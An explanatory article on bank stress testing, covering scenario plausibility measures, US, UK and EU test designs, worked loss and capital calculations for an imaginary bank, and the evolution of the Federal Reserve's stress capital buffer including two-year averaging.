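A numerical measure of plausibility would help when a commenter calls a scenario implausible and the Federal Reserve disagrees. Breuer, Jandačka, Rheinberger and Summer proposed using the Mahalanobis distance in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009). This statistic measures how unusual a combination of events is, given how much each variable normally moves and how closely the variables move together.

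Two variables are enough to show the idea. Let u be the change in unemployment and h the change in house prices, both relative to what forecasters expect. Measure each in standard deviations, a unit that reflects the typical size of that variable's movements. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) to +1 (they always move together). The distance d is then given by

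d² = (u² − 2ρuh + h²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the correlation is −0.6, so house prices tend to fall when unemployment rises. In an ordinary recession scenario, unemployment rises by two standard deviations and house prices fall by two. The top of the fraction is 4 − 4.8 + 4 = 3.2. Dividing by 0.64 gives 5, and the square root is 2.24.

Suppose unemployment and house prices both rise by two standard deviations. Each change is as large as before, so looking at the variables one at a time would show no difference in severity. But the top of the fraction becomes 4 + 4.8 + 4 = 12.8, and the distance doubles to 4.47. If the variables follow a normal distribution, about 8% of outcomes lie at least as far from the forecast as the ordinary recession, while only about one in 22,000 lie at least as far as the second scenario.

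The measure also helps when a supervisor has a view about only one variable. If unemployment rises by two standard deviations and the supervisor leaves house prices unchanged, the distance is 2.5. If house prices instead fall by the 1.2 standard deviations expected from the correlation, the distance is only 2. Breuer and his co-authors showed that, in general, the most plausible way to complete a partial scenario is to give the remaining variables their expected values given the ones already chosen. Keeping everything else constant makes the scenario less plausible, even though it may seem cautious.

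Their main proposal was to replace hand-picked scenarios with a computer search. The supervisor decides how far from normal a scenario may be, and the computer finds the scenario within that distance that costs the bank most. For example, a mortgage lender might lose $1 billion for each standard deviation that unemployment rises and another $1 billion for each that house prices fall. A credit card lender might lose $2 billion for each standard deviation that unemployment rises and be unaffected by house prices. Both would lose $4 billion in the ordinary recession scenario.

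For the mortgage lender, that is the worst scenario within a distance of 2.24. The card lender would lose more, about $4.5 billion, in an equally plausible scenario where unemployment rose by 2.24 standard deviations and house prices fell by only 1.34. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the card lender has a 2.3% chance of losing at least $4 billion, compared with 1.3% for the mortgage lender, but the two would look equally safe in a test that used a common scenario.

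A search like this needs a limit. One option is to search the region that contains a fixed share of all outcomes, say 92%. That region extends to a distance of about 2.24 with two variables and about 4.1 with ten, so a bank's worst loss would rise by about 80% even if the eight extra variables had nothing to do with its business. Breuer and his co-authors avoided this by limiting the distance instead.

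Supervisors still need judgement, because the correlations come from past data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned investors that correlations and losses can move outside historical norms under stress. If the correlation between unemployment and house prices dropped to zero in the next crisis, both of the two-standard-deviation scenarios above would lie at the same distance, 2.83. Severe recessions are also too rare for anyone to estimate their correlations well. The distance helps supervisors spot a scenario whose parts don't fit together, but a low-probability score is weak grounds for ruling out a crisis with a clear cause and a believable chain of events.

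### The Bank of England's cyclical scenario

The Bank of England also makes its test harsher in good times. Under a plan it published in 2015, it ran an "annual cyclical scenario" that assumed larger falls if credit had grown quickly and assets looked overvalued. The Federal Reserve ties its scenario to a few formulas, whereas the Bank of England's policymakers consider a wider set of risks and judge how threatening they are. This lets them respond to a credit boom that hasn't affected unemployment, but it makes the scenario harder to predict or challenge.

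The 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test replaced the annual exercise, and the Bank of England now plans a full test every other year. According to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*, the scenario combined deep recessions in Britain and abroad with large falls in asset prices, higher interest rates worldwide and the cost of misconduct, such as compensation for customers a bank has treated badly. In the scenario, British unemployment rose to 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and the Bank of England's own interest rate reached 8%.

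The most important difference from the American scenario is that interest rates rise in the British one. In a typical American recession, inflation and interest rates fall, and the Federal Reserve's scenario generally follows that pattern. Lower rates raise the value of the bonds that banks own. Higher rates reduce the value of those bonds and make it harder for borrowers to repay their loans, although banks may earn more interest. The same bank could therefore do well in one test and badly in the other.

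### Testing more than one scenario

Running several scenarios is the obvious way to deal with this. Since 2023, the Federal Reserve has added exploratory scenarios that don't affect capital requirements. The first applied a market shock, with higher inflation and a milder recession, to the largest American banks.

In 2024, the Federal Reserve tried four scenarios in addition to its main one. Two of them assumed that banks suddenly had to pay much more for their deposits. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.7 percentage points when this happened during the more severe of two recessions, and by 1.1 points during the less severe one. The main scenario is a poor test of a sudden rise in deposit costs because interest rates usually fall in it. In 2023, several American banks failed after interest rates rose sharply.

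In the other two 2024 scenarios, five large hedge funds failed under different market conditions. The largest banks would have lost between $70 billion and $85 billion, losses they could have absorbed.

Extra scenarios take time and money, and supervisors learn less from one that resembles the others. If the worst result sets the capital requirement, as it now will for the two market shocks, adding a scenario can raise the requirement but not lower it. Banks have less reason to act on extra results that have no consequences. But the exploratory approach lets supervisors try unusual ideas without a dispute over capital, which is probably why they have used it for risks they understand poorly, including climate change.

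The Bank of England has extended the approach from banks to private markets, where funds lend to or invest in companies without going through a public exchange. Its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* is meant to be about as severe as the bank test. Milliken reported for Reuters that in the scenario, a geopolitical shock disrupts supplies of computer hardware and causes a deep global recession, in which the British economy shrinks by 4% and interest rates rise to 7%. The Bank of England wants to learn how firms would respond, because sales by one fund could push down prices for others.

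### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from a bad outcome, such as a bank's failure, and works backwards to what could cause it. This is useful because people tend to choose scenarios they have already thought of. A bank that has to explain how it could fail may discover that it depends on one supplier, country or source of funding that a standard recession would not affect.

The distance measure makes this idea precise. A worst-case search fixes how plausible the scenario must be and finds the largest loss, while a reverse test fixes the loss and finds the most plausible scenario that causes it. For the two lenders above, the nearest scenario that costs the mortgage lender $4 billion is at a distance of 2.24. The card lender can lose the same amount at a distance of 2, in a less unusual recession.

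Bank failures often involve events that have no useful statistical history. The European Central Bank chose a reverse test for its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, which covered 110 of the banks it supervises directly. It asked each bank to identify the geopolitical events most likely to reduce its CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. A three-point fall would take a bank from 12% to 9%, which is a serious loss but well short of failure. The banks also had to consider how the events would affect their funding and access to cash.

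A common scenario would have suited geopolitical risk poorly, because a war or a round of sanctions could be disastrous for a bank with a subsidiary in the affected country and almost irrelevant to a domestic mortgage lender. Letting each bank find its own scenario makes the test more relevant to that bank, but the results are much harder to compare. The test is designed so that every bank reaches roughly the same loss, so the useful information is which scenario causes the loss and how likely that scenario is. A bank that wants to look safe can pick a scenario so unlikely that nobody would worry about it, and supervisors have to know the bank well enough to spot a more likely one.

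## How is a scenario turned into a bank's losses and capital?

For each quarter of the scenario, supervisors add a bank's projected income to its capital, subtract its projected losses and divide the result by its risk-weighted assets. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating these numbers.

### What the banks hand over

American banks regularly report their loans, securities and trading positions to the Federal Reserve. For trading positions, the reports include sensitivities, meaning how much a position gains or loses when a market price moves by a given amount. European banks fill in the EBA's templates. That has been a heavy burden, and the draft rules for 2027 cut the number of data points by 55%, largely by reusing figures banks already report, according to XBRL International's *EBA consults early on a simplified, climate-aware stress test* (2026).

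The Federal Reserve feeds the data and the scenario into 21 component models. Most of the models estimate one kind of loss or income each, and the rest combine these estimates into capital ratios.

### Loan losses

For most types of loan, the Federal Reserve multiplies three numbers in each quarter:

loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default.

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank never gets back. Exposure at default is what the borrower owes when it defaults, which can be more than today's balance because companies in trouble often draw on their credit lines before defaulting.

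The scenario affects each of these numbers differently. Higher unemployment mainly raises the probability of default, while lower house prices raise the loss given default. Suppose a borrower defaults owing 90 on a house worth 100, and selling the house costs 10% of its price. If prices haven't moved, the bank recovers the full 90. If they have fallen by 30%, the house sells for 70, and the bank keeps 63 and loses 27, or 30% of the loan.

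Bank A, the imaginary bank, has 60 billion of CET1 capital and 500 billion of risk-weighted assets. Suppose that 6% of its 400 billion of mortgages default during the scenario and that it loses 40% of the amount owed on those. Its loss is 400 × 6% × 40% = 9.6 billion, or 2.4% of its mortgages. For now, assume that it loses nothing on its business loans.

The Federal Reserve (2026) projected loss rates of 1.5% on ordinary American mortgages, 9.0% on loans to companies and 17.1% on credit cards. A bank's overall loss rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of loans. Among the 32 banks tested, it ranged from 0.7% at Charles Schwab to 20.7% at Synchrony, a credit card lender.

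### Trading, counterparty and operational losses

Trading losses come from applying the global market shock to each bank's positions. A bank can also lose money when a counterparty, the other side of a trade, fails or looks more likely to fail. In the American test, only one counterparty fails. In the EBA's *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), a draft of the rules for the next European test, between two and five fail, chosen from the bank's 40 largest counterparties by exposure. Suppose Bank A's trading and counterparty losses total 10 billion.

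Operational losses come from failed systems, fraud, lawsuits and similar events. They are only loosely related to unemployment or share prices, so a recession scenario gives little basis for estimating them. We assume Bank A has operational losses of 3 billion.

### Revenue

The bank can offset these losses with its pre-provision net revenue, which is its interest and fee income minus its running costs. The Federal Reserve models 24 items of income and expense separately to calculate this figure, then adjusts the result for operational losses and the cost of disposing of repossessed property.

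A bank with heavy losses may still lose little capital if it earns enough. Synchrony had the highest loan loss rate of the 32 banks tested in 2026, yet its capital ratio fell by only 0.1 percentage points because the interest it charges on cards more than covered the losses. First Citizens had a much lower loss rate, 8.6%, but its ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7%.

Errors in projected revenue therefore matter as much as errors in projected losses. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that in its current models, higher interest income before the test leads to higher projected income in the recession, and it gives this as one reason for the small fall in capital in the 2026 test. The projection is reasonable if the extra income will last, but some of that income came from rapid loan growth, and fast-growing loan books often turn out worse than they looked.

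### Bank A's result

Suppose Bank A earns 8 billion. The table sets its result beside the Federal Reserve's totals for 2026.

| | Bank A, billions | 32 US banks, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-provision net revenue | +8.0 | +719.0 |
| Loan losses (for the US banks, provisions) | −9.6 | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −10.0 | −37.1 |
| Operational losses | −3.0 | already in revenue |
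| Securities and other losses | none | −46.0 |
| Result before tax | −14.6 | +1.2 |

Bank A's capital falls from 60 billion to 45.4 billion. Suppose also that its risk-weighted assets rise to 520 billion because the borrowers that have not defaulted now look riskier. Its CET1 ratio is then 45.4 ÷ 520, or about 8.7%, down from 12%.

This calculation leaves out tax and dividends. If Bank A could claim full tax relief on its loss at 30%, the rate the EBA prescribes, it would get back 4.4 billion and end with a capital ratio of 9.6%. Capital rules limit how much of such a claim a bank can count, so the ratio would probably be lower. Each billion paid in dividends would reduce it by another 0.2 percentage points.

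The answer is sensitive to the assumptions about loans:

| Assumption changed | Loan losses, billions | Final capital, billions | Final CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 45.4 | 8.7% |
| Bank A loses 50% on each defaulted mortgage | 12.0 | 43.0 | 8.3% |
| 9% of mortgages default | 14.4 | 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Both of these | 18.0 | 37.0 | 7.1% |
| Business loans also lose 9% | 36.6 | 18.4 | 3.5% |

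Because the formula multiplies its inputs, two errors in the same direction have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. The last row uses the American loss rate for company loans, which takes Bank A below the 4.5% minimum. But Bank A's revenue is also low by American standards, at 0.9% of its assets compared with 3.0% for the 32 banks. At 3.0%, it would earn 27 billion after operational losses and end with a capital ratio of 7.8%, even with the American loss rate for company loans.

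### The path matters as well as the total

The American banks broke even over the nine quarters, but their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points to its low in the fourth quarter, because the losses came early while the income came in steadily. The ratio had recovered to 12.7% by the end, almost where it started.

The Federal Reserve applies the whole market shock in the first quarter, on the grounds that markets can collapse without warning. Its treatment of loans also brings losses forward, because each bank must keep an allowance large enough to cover the next four quarters of expected losses. Suppose a bank has been losing $1 billion a quarter and has an allowance of $4 billion. If the model now projects losses of $3 billion in each of the next four quarters, the allowance must rise to $12 billion immediately. The bank takes a $9 billion charge in the current quarter, $1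 billion for actual losses and $8 billion to increase the allowance.

Banks' capital ratios reach their lowest points at different times. Goldman Sachs's ratio fell from 14.3% to 11.4%, then rose to 16.5% by the end of the scenario. The ratio at Ally, which lends mostly to car buyers, fell to 7.8% and was still at that level at the end.

### Why the bank isn't allowed to shrink

A bank can repair its capital ratio by lending less. After its losses, Bank A could get back to 12% by cutting its risk-weighted assets from 520 billion to about 378 billion. That would mean refusing to renew more than a quarter of its lending, by risk-weighted amount, in the middle of a recession. One bank might do this without much harm to others, but if every large bank did it, companies and households would lose credit just when they needed it.

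Supervisors rule this out by assuming the balance sheet stays the same size. The Federal Reserve says the purpose is to stop banks from planning to "shrink to health" and to make sure they have enough capital to keep lending. The EBA's version is particularly strict. When a loan matures, the bank must replace it with a similar one. It can't count a share issue or the sale of a business unless it completed the deal before the test's starting date, and even banks under formal restructuring plans get no exemption.

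The assumption means the test predicts poorly what a bank would do, since real managers would cut lending, costs and dividends. The test is better understood as a requirement that the bank be able to absorb the losses without making those cuts.

The two authorities treat risk weights differently. In the American projections, risk-weighted assets fall only slightly, from $12.58 trillion to $12.54 trillion. European banks must recalculate theirs using the scenario's default and loss rates, and the total for credit risk can't fall below its starting level. Bank A's rise to 520 billion is closer to the European approach. With risk-weighted assets fixed at 500 billion, its capital ratio would have ended at 9.1%.

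### Whose models?

The Federal Reserve runs its own models, so no bank can improve its result by making optimistic assumptions. It also applies the same models to every bank, which makes the results easier to compare. The Federal Reserve says its models can't capture everything specific to a bank because it is committed to keeping them independent, comparable and simple.

In the 2026 results, for example, at least eight banks, including PNC and the American arms of HSBC and Santander, have exactly the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%. Eight different groups of customers would be very unlikely to produce the same rate, so the Federal Reserve presumably applied a standard one where a bank had too few card loans to model separately. That is sensible for a small portfolio, but a bank with unusually careful card customers doesn't get a lower projected loss rate.

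SIFMA, a securities industry association, and other trade groups asked the Federal Reserve in their *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026) to split loans and other exposures into finer categories. Their members want lower capital requirements, so the groups are not neutral, but the technical point is fair, because a coarse model requires too much capital from the safer banks in each category and too little from the riskier ones.

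In the European method, banks use their own models, which can reflect what they know about their borrowers. They also have an obvious reason to choose the gentler of two defensible models. The EBA's answer is to limit what they can project:

| What the bank projects | Limit in the draft 2027 rules |
|---|---|
| Net interest income | Can't rise in the adverse scenario |
| Income from trading clients | At most 80% of its average over the past three years |
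| Loans in default | None recovers, and the bank can't release provisions against them |
| Number of failing counterparties | Set for each bank, from two to five |

For example, if a bank earned 10, 12 and 14 million from trading clients over three years, it can project at most 9.6 million, even if its own model predicts 13 million. The EBA requires banks to use prescribed parameters for fee income and for losses on government debt, and their interest margins should follow set formulas.

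Banks then submit their results several times, and supervisors check and question each submission, according to the EBA's *FAQs on 2025 EU wide stress test* (2025). Supervisors can learn from this why a bank's figures differ from its peers', which a purely top-down test doesn't allow. But they start with the bank's number and have to argue it down, and the bank knows its own loans better than they do. Every cap and prescribed formula also removes some of the detail that justified using the banks' models.

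The systems overlap, because large American banks must also run their own tests using the Federal Reserve's scenario. The Federal Reserve's projections still determine the official result.

### How far do the models disagree?

The Federal Reserve reports that its total provisions for loan losses in the severe scenario are similar to those projected in the banks' own tests by banks that use the current American accounting standard. This is mildly reassuring, but some of the agreement could be a coincidence, because the banks must cover losses over the whole life of a loan, while the Federal Reserve looks only four quarters ahead.

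Similar totals can also hide large disagreements about individual banks, which matter because each bank's capital requirement depends on its own figures. If two banks each project losses of 10 billion and the supervisor projects 15 billion for one and 5 billion for the other, both totals are 20 billion.

The Federal Reserve's own revisions show the uncertainty more directly. It calculated that the model changes it proposed for 2026 would have raised banks' stressed CET1 ratios by an average of 0.29 percentage points in the previous two years' tests, according to *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. For Bank A, that would be worth 1.5 billion of capital, with no change to the bank or the scenario. Smaller banks would have done worse because of changes to the revenue models. The Federal Reserve generally kept the 2025 models for the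 2026 test while it reviewed comments, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

Such comparisons measure how much models disagree, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Most of the models rely on how losses moved with the economy in the past, when severe recessions were rare. The 2009 test is still the nearest thing to a real check, because unemployment turned out worse than in the scenario, yet loan losses were well below the supervisors' projections.

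### What happens when everyone reacts at once?

Both methods share a larger omission. They calculate each bank's result separately, as if its reactions had no effect on anyone else.

In a crisis, a fund that needs cash may sell bonds, which pushes down their price. Other holders of those bonds then record losses, and some have to sell too. The test leaves out this chain because it assumes that banks' balance sheets stay unchanged, so banks never sell assets. The same assumption largely rules out runs. Under the EBA's rules, a bank replaces maturing debt with similar debt, so it may pay more to borrow but doesn't lose its funding. The counterparty defaults capture the first step of contagion between banks, but the models don't estimate which other firms would fail as a result.

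The scenario partly accounts for forced selling because its falls in market prices draw on past crises, which included such selling. But the size of those falls is a chosen input, so it stays the same no matter how many firms in the test would need to sell.

Funds, insurers and pension schemes also hold a large share of the assets that might be sold, but bank tests don't cover them. This gap became clear in Britain in autumn 2022, when a crisis in the market for gilts (UK government bonds) hit pension funds and their asset managers. The Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario the following June.

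About 50 firms took part in the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario exercise, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in derivatives markets (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results*, 2024). The scenario combined a sudden jump in yields on gilts and sterling corporate bonds with the default of a hedge fund. The Bank studied how the firms would respond and how their responses would interact. It wanted to know whether important markets would keep working, rather than whether any particular firm would survive (law firm A&O Shearman, *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise*, 2024).

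The most useful finding was that repo became harder to get in the scenario. Repo is short-term borrowing in which a firm sells bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back, and many non-banks count on it when they need cash quickly. Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress* reports that banks cut their risks and worried about whether borrowers would repay, so some non-banks didn't receive all the repo funding they expected. The Bank of England called this a "significant mismatch in expectations", according to mallowstreet's *TPR to improve data collection as BoE warns of vulnerabilities*.

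A test of one firm could easily miss this. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow an extra 2 billion in a crisis, but banks are willing to lend only an extra 12 billion in total. Each fund's plan looks sound by itself, but together the funds need 8 billion more than the banks will lend. Those that can't borrow enough may have to sell gilts into a falling market.

The exercise also found that changes made since recent market shocks had strengthened the gilt market, and that pension schemes were better prepared than in 2022. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* describes considerable resilience, but adds that non-banks' overconfidence about getting cash could have made the shock worse under somewhat different conditions. A single scenario doesn't test those other conditions. Firms also had to say what they would do in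 a crisis, and they may behave differently when their own money is at risk.

The exercise's results are more relevant to how markets and central banks prepare than to Bank A's 8.7%, because they don't include a figure that a supervisor could subtract from it. The Bank of England has since sought the ability to lend directly to some non-banks when core markets are under strain, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Seeks Ability to Lend to Non-Bank Financial Institutions*, because banks are unlikely to supply all the extra repo funding those firms would want.

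## How did US stress tests come to set banks' capital requirements?

At first, the Federal Reserve used its annual stress tests to decide whether large banks could make planned dividend payments and share buybacks. Since 2020 it has used each bank's result to help set that bank's capital requirement. Banks had complained that the earlier system was unpredictable, and they soon made much the same complaint about the new one.

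### The veto over dividends

Many large American banks kept paying dividends in 2007–09 while their losses grew and the government was supplying them with capital, as Hirtle documented in a 2014 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a Federal Reserve proposal from April 2025, cites her work to explain why the Fed introduced capital buffers after the crisis. A dollar paid to shareholders reduces capital as much as a dollar lost on a bad loan, so supervisors who want banks to survive a recession have to care about payouts too.

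In 2011 the Federal Reserve ran its first Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR). Each bank submitted a capital plan that included its intended payouts, and the Federal Reserve could object to the plan and restrict the payouts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately required an annual supervisory stress test, known as DFAST, which estimated how much capital each bank would lose. The Federal Reserve used this estimate in CCAR to judge the bank's plan. It projected most DFAST losses with its own models, whereas supervisors in 2009 had started from the banks' estimates (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*).

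The Fed could object to a plan if the payouts would take the bank's capital below a required minimum in the stress scenario. CCAR assumed that a bank would make all its planned payouts even during the recession. Suppose Bank A, which ends the scenario with 45.4 billion of capital before payouts and 520 billion of risk-weighted assets, planned to pay out 25 billion. That would leave it with 20.4 billion, or 3.9% of risk-weighted assets, which is below the 4.5% minimum. It could pay out at most 22 billion without falling below the minimum.

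The Federal Reserve could also object to a bank's capital plan because the bank planned badly, even if it passed the numerical test. Each bank had to project its own results in the scenario with its own models, which let supervisors see how well its managers understood its risks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's plan on these qualitative grounds, although the bank had enough capital to pass. Such a review can catch weaknesses that a standard model would miss, such as a bank not knowing what it owns. But it depends on examiners' judgement, and banks criticised it as subjective.

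The Federal Reserve eventually gave up this power and moved the assessment of capital planning into its ordinary examinations. In 2021 it deleted the qualitative objection from its rules. The Federal Reserve noted that every bank had by then passed the required number of reviews, so the objection no longer applied to any of them.

### Lighter rules for smaller banks

In April 2018, the Federal Reserve was still drafting capital rules for all banking groups with at least $50 billion of assets. A law passed that year, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, required annual supervisory tests only for those with $250 billion or more. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion would face "periodic" tests, though the Federal Reserve could apply stricter standards if it judged that their risks justified doing so.

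In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, so that requirements would depend on risk as well as size. The last column shows how many of the 32 banks in the 2026 test were in each category.

| Category | Main criteria | Supervisory test | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | American banks of global systemic importance | Every year | 8 |
| II | $700 billion of assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity | Every year | 1 |
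| III | $250 billion of assets, or $75 billion of certain riskier activities or funding | Every year | 12 |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion of assets | Every second year | 11 |

The rules also ended the requirement that Category IV banks run their own tests, according to Reg Report's *Fed final rule conforms capital planning requirements with 2019 framework* (2021). These banks can volunteer for the supervisory test in an off year, and the Federal Reserve can require them to take it, as it did with three in 2023. A two-year cycle saves work, but a bank can change a great deal in two years. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever having taken the supervisory test.

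### The stress capital buffer

By the late 2010s, large banks faced two parallel systems. They had to meet ordinary capital requirements all the time, and once a year they had to get through CCAR. According to Barr, banks complained that CCAR was so opaque that they planned smaller payouts and held more capital just to be safe. The Federal Reserve proposed merging the two systems in *Amendments to the Regulatory Capital, Capital Plan, and Stress Test Rules* (2018) and adopted the merger in *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020). It replaced the fixed 2.5% conservation buffer with one that differs from bank to bank:

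stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets).

Bank A's ratio falls by 3.3 percentage points, from 12% to 8.7%. If it plans to pay 2.5 billion in dividends over the year, that adds 0.5 points, so its buffer is 3.8%. Assume that it also faces a 2% surcharge for systemic importance. Its total requirement is then

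4.5% minimum + 3.8% stress capital buffer + 2% surcharge = 10.3%.

That requirement comes to 51.5 billion of capital on Bank A's current risk-weighted assets of 500 billion. The bank has 60 billion, 8.5 billion more than it needs.

The formula uses the lowest point in the scenario, so a later recovery like Goldman Sachs's in the 2026 test makes no difference.

The 2020 reform also ended quantitative objections to banks' capital plans and stopped assuming that banks would make all their planned payouts during the recession, according to the rule summary in AI Analytics' *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020). The formula includes one year of dividends and no buybacks, presumably because a bank can stop buying its own shares more easily than it can cut its dividend. A bank that falls below its total requirement now faces automatic limits on payouts and discretionary bonuses instead of an objection.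 It therefore knows the consequences in advance and can change its dividends during the year without seeking a new decision, as long as it stays above the requirement.

Each bank receives a preliminary buffer in June. It can then reduce its planned dividends, which lowers the buffer, or ask the Federal Reserve within 15 days to reconsider. Goldman Sachs asked for reconsideration in 2024 and won a small reduction. When Morgan Stanley asked in 2025, the Federal Reserve delayed the bank's final requirement while it considered the request.

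For many banks, the 2.5% floor matters more than the test. The median projected fall in 2026 was 1.8 points. A bank with that result could plan dividends of up to 0.7% of its risk-weighted assets and still have a buffer of 2.5%, the same as the old fixed rule required. The test adds most to the requirements of banks with large trading books and others with unusually heavy projected losses.

### Why requirements jumped from year to year

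American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* (2025) gives the total CET1 requirements of several banks:

| Bank | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank's American arm | 13.8% | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 11.4% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Citigroup | 12.3% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

Deutsche Bank's American arm is in Category III and pays no systemic surcharge, so subtracting the 4.5% minimum from its total requirement gives its stress capital buffer. That buffer went from 9.3% to 13.9% and then to 11.5%. If Bank A's buffer rose by 4.6 points in one year and it had no capital to spare, it would need another 23 billion. Requirements can also fall sharply, as Goldman Sachs's total did from 13.7% in 2024 to 10.9% in 2025.

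The Federal Reserve says a bank's result can change because of the bank's own balance sheet and income, the state of the economy at the start of the test, the scenario or the models. Banks with large trading books are particularly exposed to changes in the scenario, because the global market shock and the default of a major counterparty can account for much of their losses.

Some of this movement is desirable. If a bank doubles its lending to risky companies, its requirement should rise. The complaint is much stronger when a bank has hardly changed and its requirement moves because the Federal Reserve picked a different market shock.

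Until now, banks have had only about three months to adjust, from the results in June to the new requirement on 1 October. A bank without enough spare capital can keep more of its profits, cut its lending or sell new shares. Selling shares in a hurry is expensive, since investors may demand a discount if they suspect that the managers know something bad. Many banks therefore hold capital above the requirement in case it rises.

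The Federal Reserve argues that this can reduce lending. The studies it cites mostly measure the effects of higher capital requirements, so they are weaker evidence that fluctuating requirements do harm. The extra capital that banks hold as a precaution also makes them safer, and banks could choose to hold less of it if the requirement became more predictable, even if its level stayed the same.

### The 2026 results and the freeze

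The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion in the June 2026 scenario, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on commercial and industrial loans and $75 billion on commercial property loans. The banks' combined CET1 ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

The fall was smaller than the 1.8 points of 2025, although loan losses were higher. Banks' loan balances had grown by about 10% during 2025, and some parts of the scenario were harsher, with share prices falling by 58% instead of 50%. The Federal Reserve estimated that higher loan losses made the fall 0.2 points larger. Interest rates fell less than in the previous scenario, so banks gained less on their bonds, which added another 0.2 points. Higher interest income more than offset these two effects, reducing the fall by 0.5 points, and other factors reduced it by another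 0.1. The comparison is rough because fewer banks took the 2025 test.

The Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to freeze banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models, so these results did not lead to new buffers in October. It had put the models out for comment the previous autumn, while bank trade groups were suing it over the test's secrecy. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the groups dropped the case in December 2026.

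By freezing the buffers, the Federal Reserve avoided setting banks' requirements with the old models and then changing them a year later with the new ones. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that the freeze kept buffers at "outdated levels" when the Federal Reserve could have used a test based on banks' latest risks.

Some banks might have preferred the update. Deutsche Bank's American arm had a buffer of 11.5% from 2025, but the projected fall in its capital ratio in the 2026 test was 8.2 points. Unless it planned large dividends, the normal procedure would have reduced its requirement by up to 3.3 points. The freeze would have benefited a bank whose risks had grown.

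### Averaging two years of results

The Federal Reserve adopted two-year averaging on 30 September 2026. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The first average should therefore combine the 2027 and 2028 tests.

Under the April 2025 proposal, which the final rule largely follows, the Federal Reserve averages the largest fall in the CET1 ratio from each of the two tests, adds the current year's planned dividends, and then applies the 2.5% floor. It leaves dividends out of the average because the bank chooses them and can change them after seeing its result.

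The table follows Bank A through four tests, with planned dividends of 0.5% every year:

| Test | Largest fall in CET1 ratio, points | Buffer from that test alone | Buffer with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.6% | no earlier test |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

After the second test, the average fall is 2.7 points, which gives a buffer of 3.2% and a total requirement of 9.7%, compared with 10.3% without averaging. After the third, averaging raises the requirement. The result also depends on the order of the steps. If the Federal Reserve raised the 1.7-point fall to 2.5 before averaging, Bank A's buffer after the third test would be 3.4% instead of 3.0%.

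Averaging can therefore raise buffers as well as lower them. The banks' combined ratio fell by 2.8 points in the 2024 test and 1.8 in the 2025 test. American Banker's *Banks cruise through Fed stress tests, earning capital break* (2025) put the average at 2.3 points, so banks as a group would have had higher buffers under averaging than under the 2025 results alone. The Federal Reserve considered averaging only the increases and letting decreases take effect at once, which would have given Bank A a buffer of 2.5% after the third test. It rejected the idea because requirements would have been lower on average and fluctuated more.

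Under the proposal, a Category IV bank that takes the test every second year keeps a buffer based on its latest result instead of an average. If a merger or another major change leads the Federal Reserve to recalculate a bank's buffer, the new figure also comes from a single test, because the earlier test covered a different business.

The Federal Reserve expects the changes it adopted in September to reduce the year-to-year volatility of requirements by about 50%. That figure appears to cover the whole package. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed estimated that averaging alone would reduce volatility by 17% across all the banks and by 44% for global systemically important banks. It measured volatility as the average size of the annual change in the buffer, whether up or down, using tests from 2019 to 2024. A three-year average would have reduced volatility by about 40% across all the banks, but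 it would have relied on even older data.

The proposal's main drawback is that it relies on older data. It would also move the start of each new requirement from 1 October to 1 January, to give banks more time to prepare. By that January, the balance sheets behind the two tests would be one and two years old, or 18 months on average. Adriana Kugler, then a Fed governor, voted for the proposal but worried about giving both years equal weight, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. If a bank expanded quickly into risky lending, its first new buffer would reflect only half of the effect.

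### Should the test set requirements at all?

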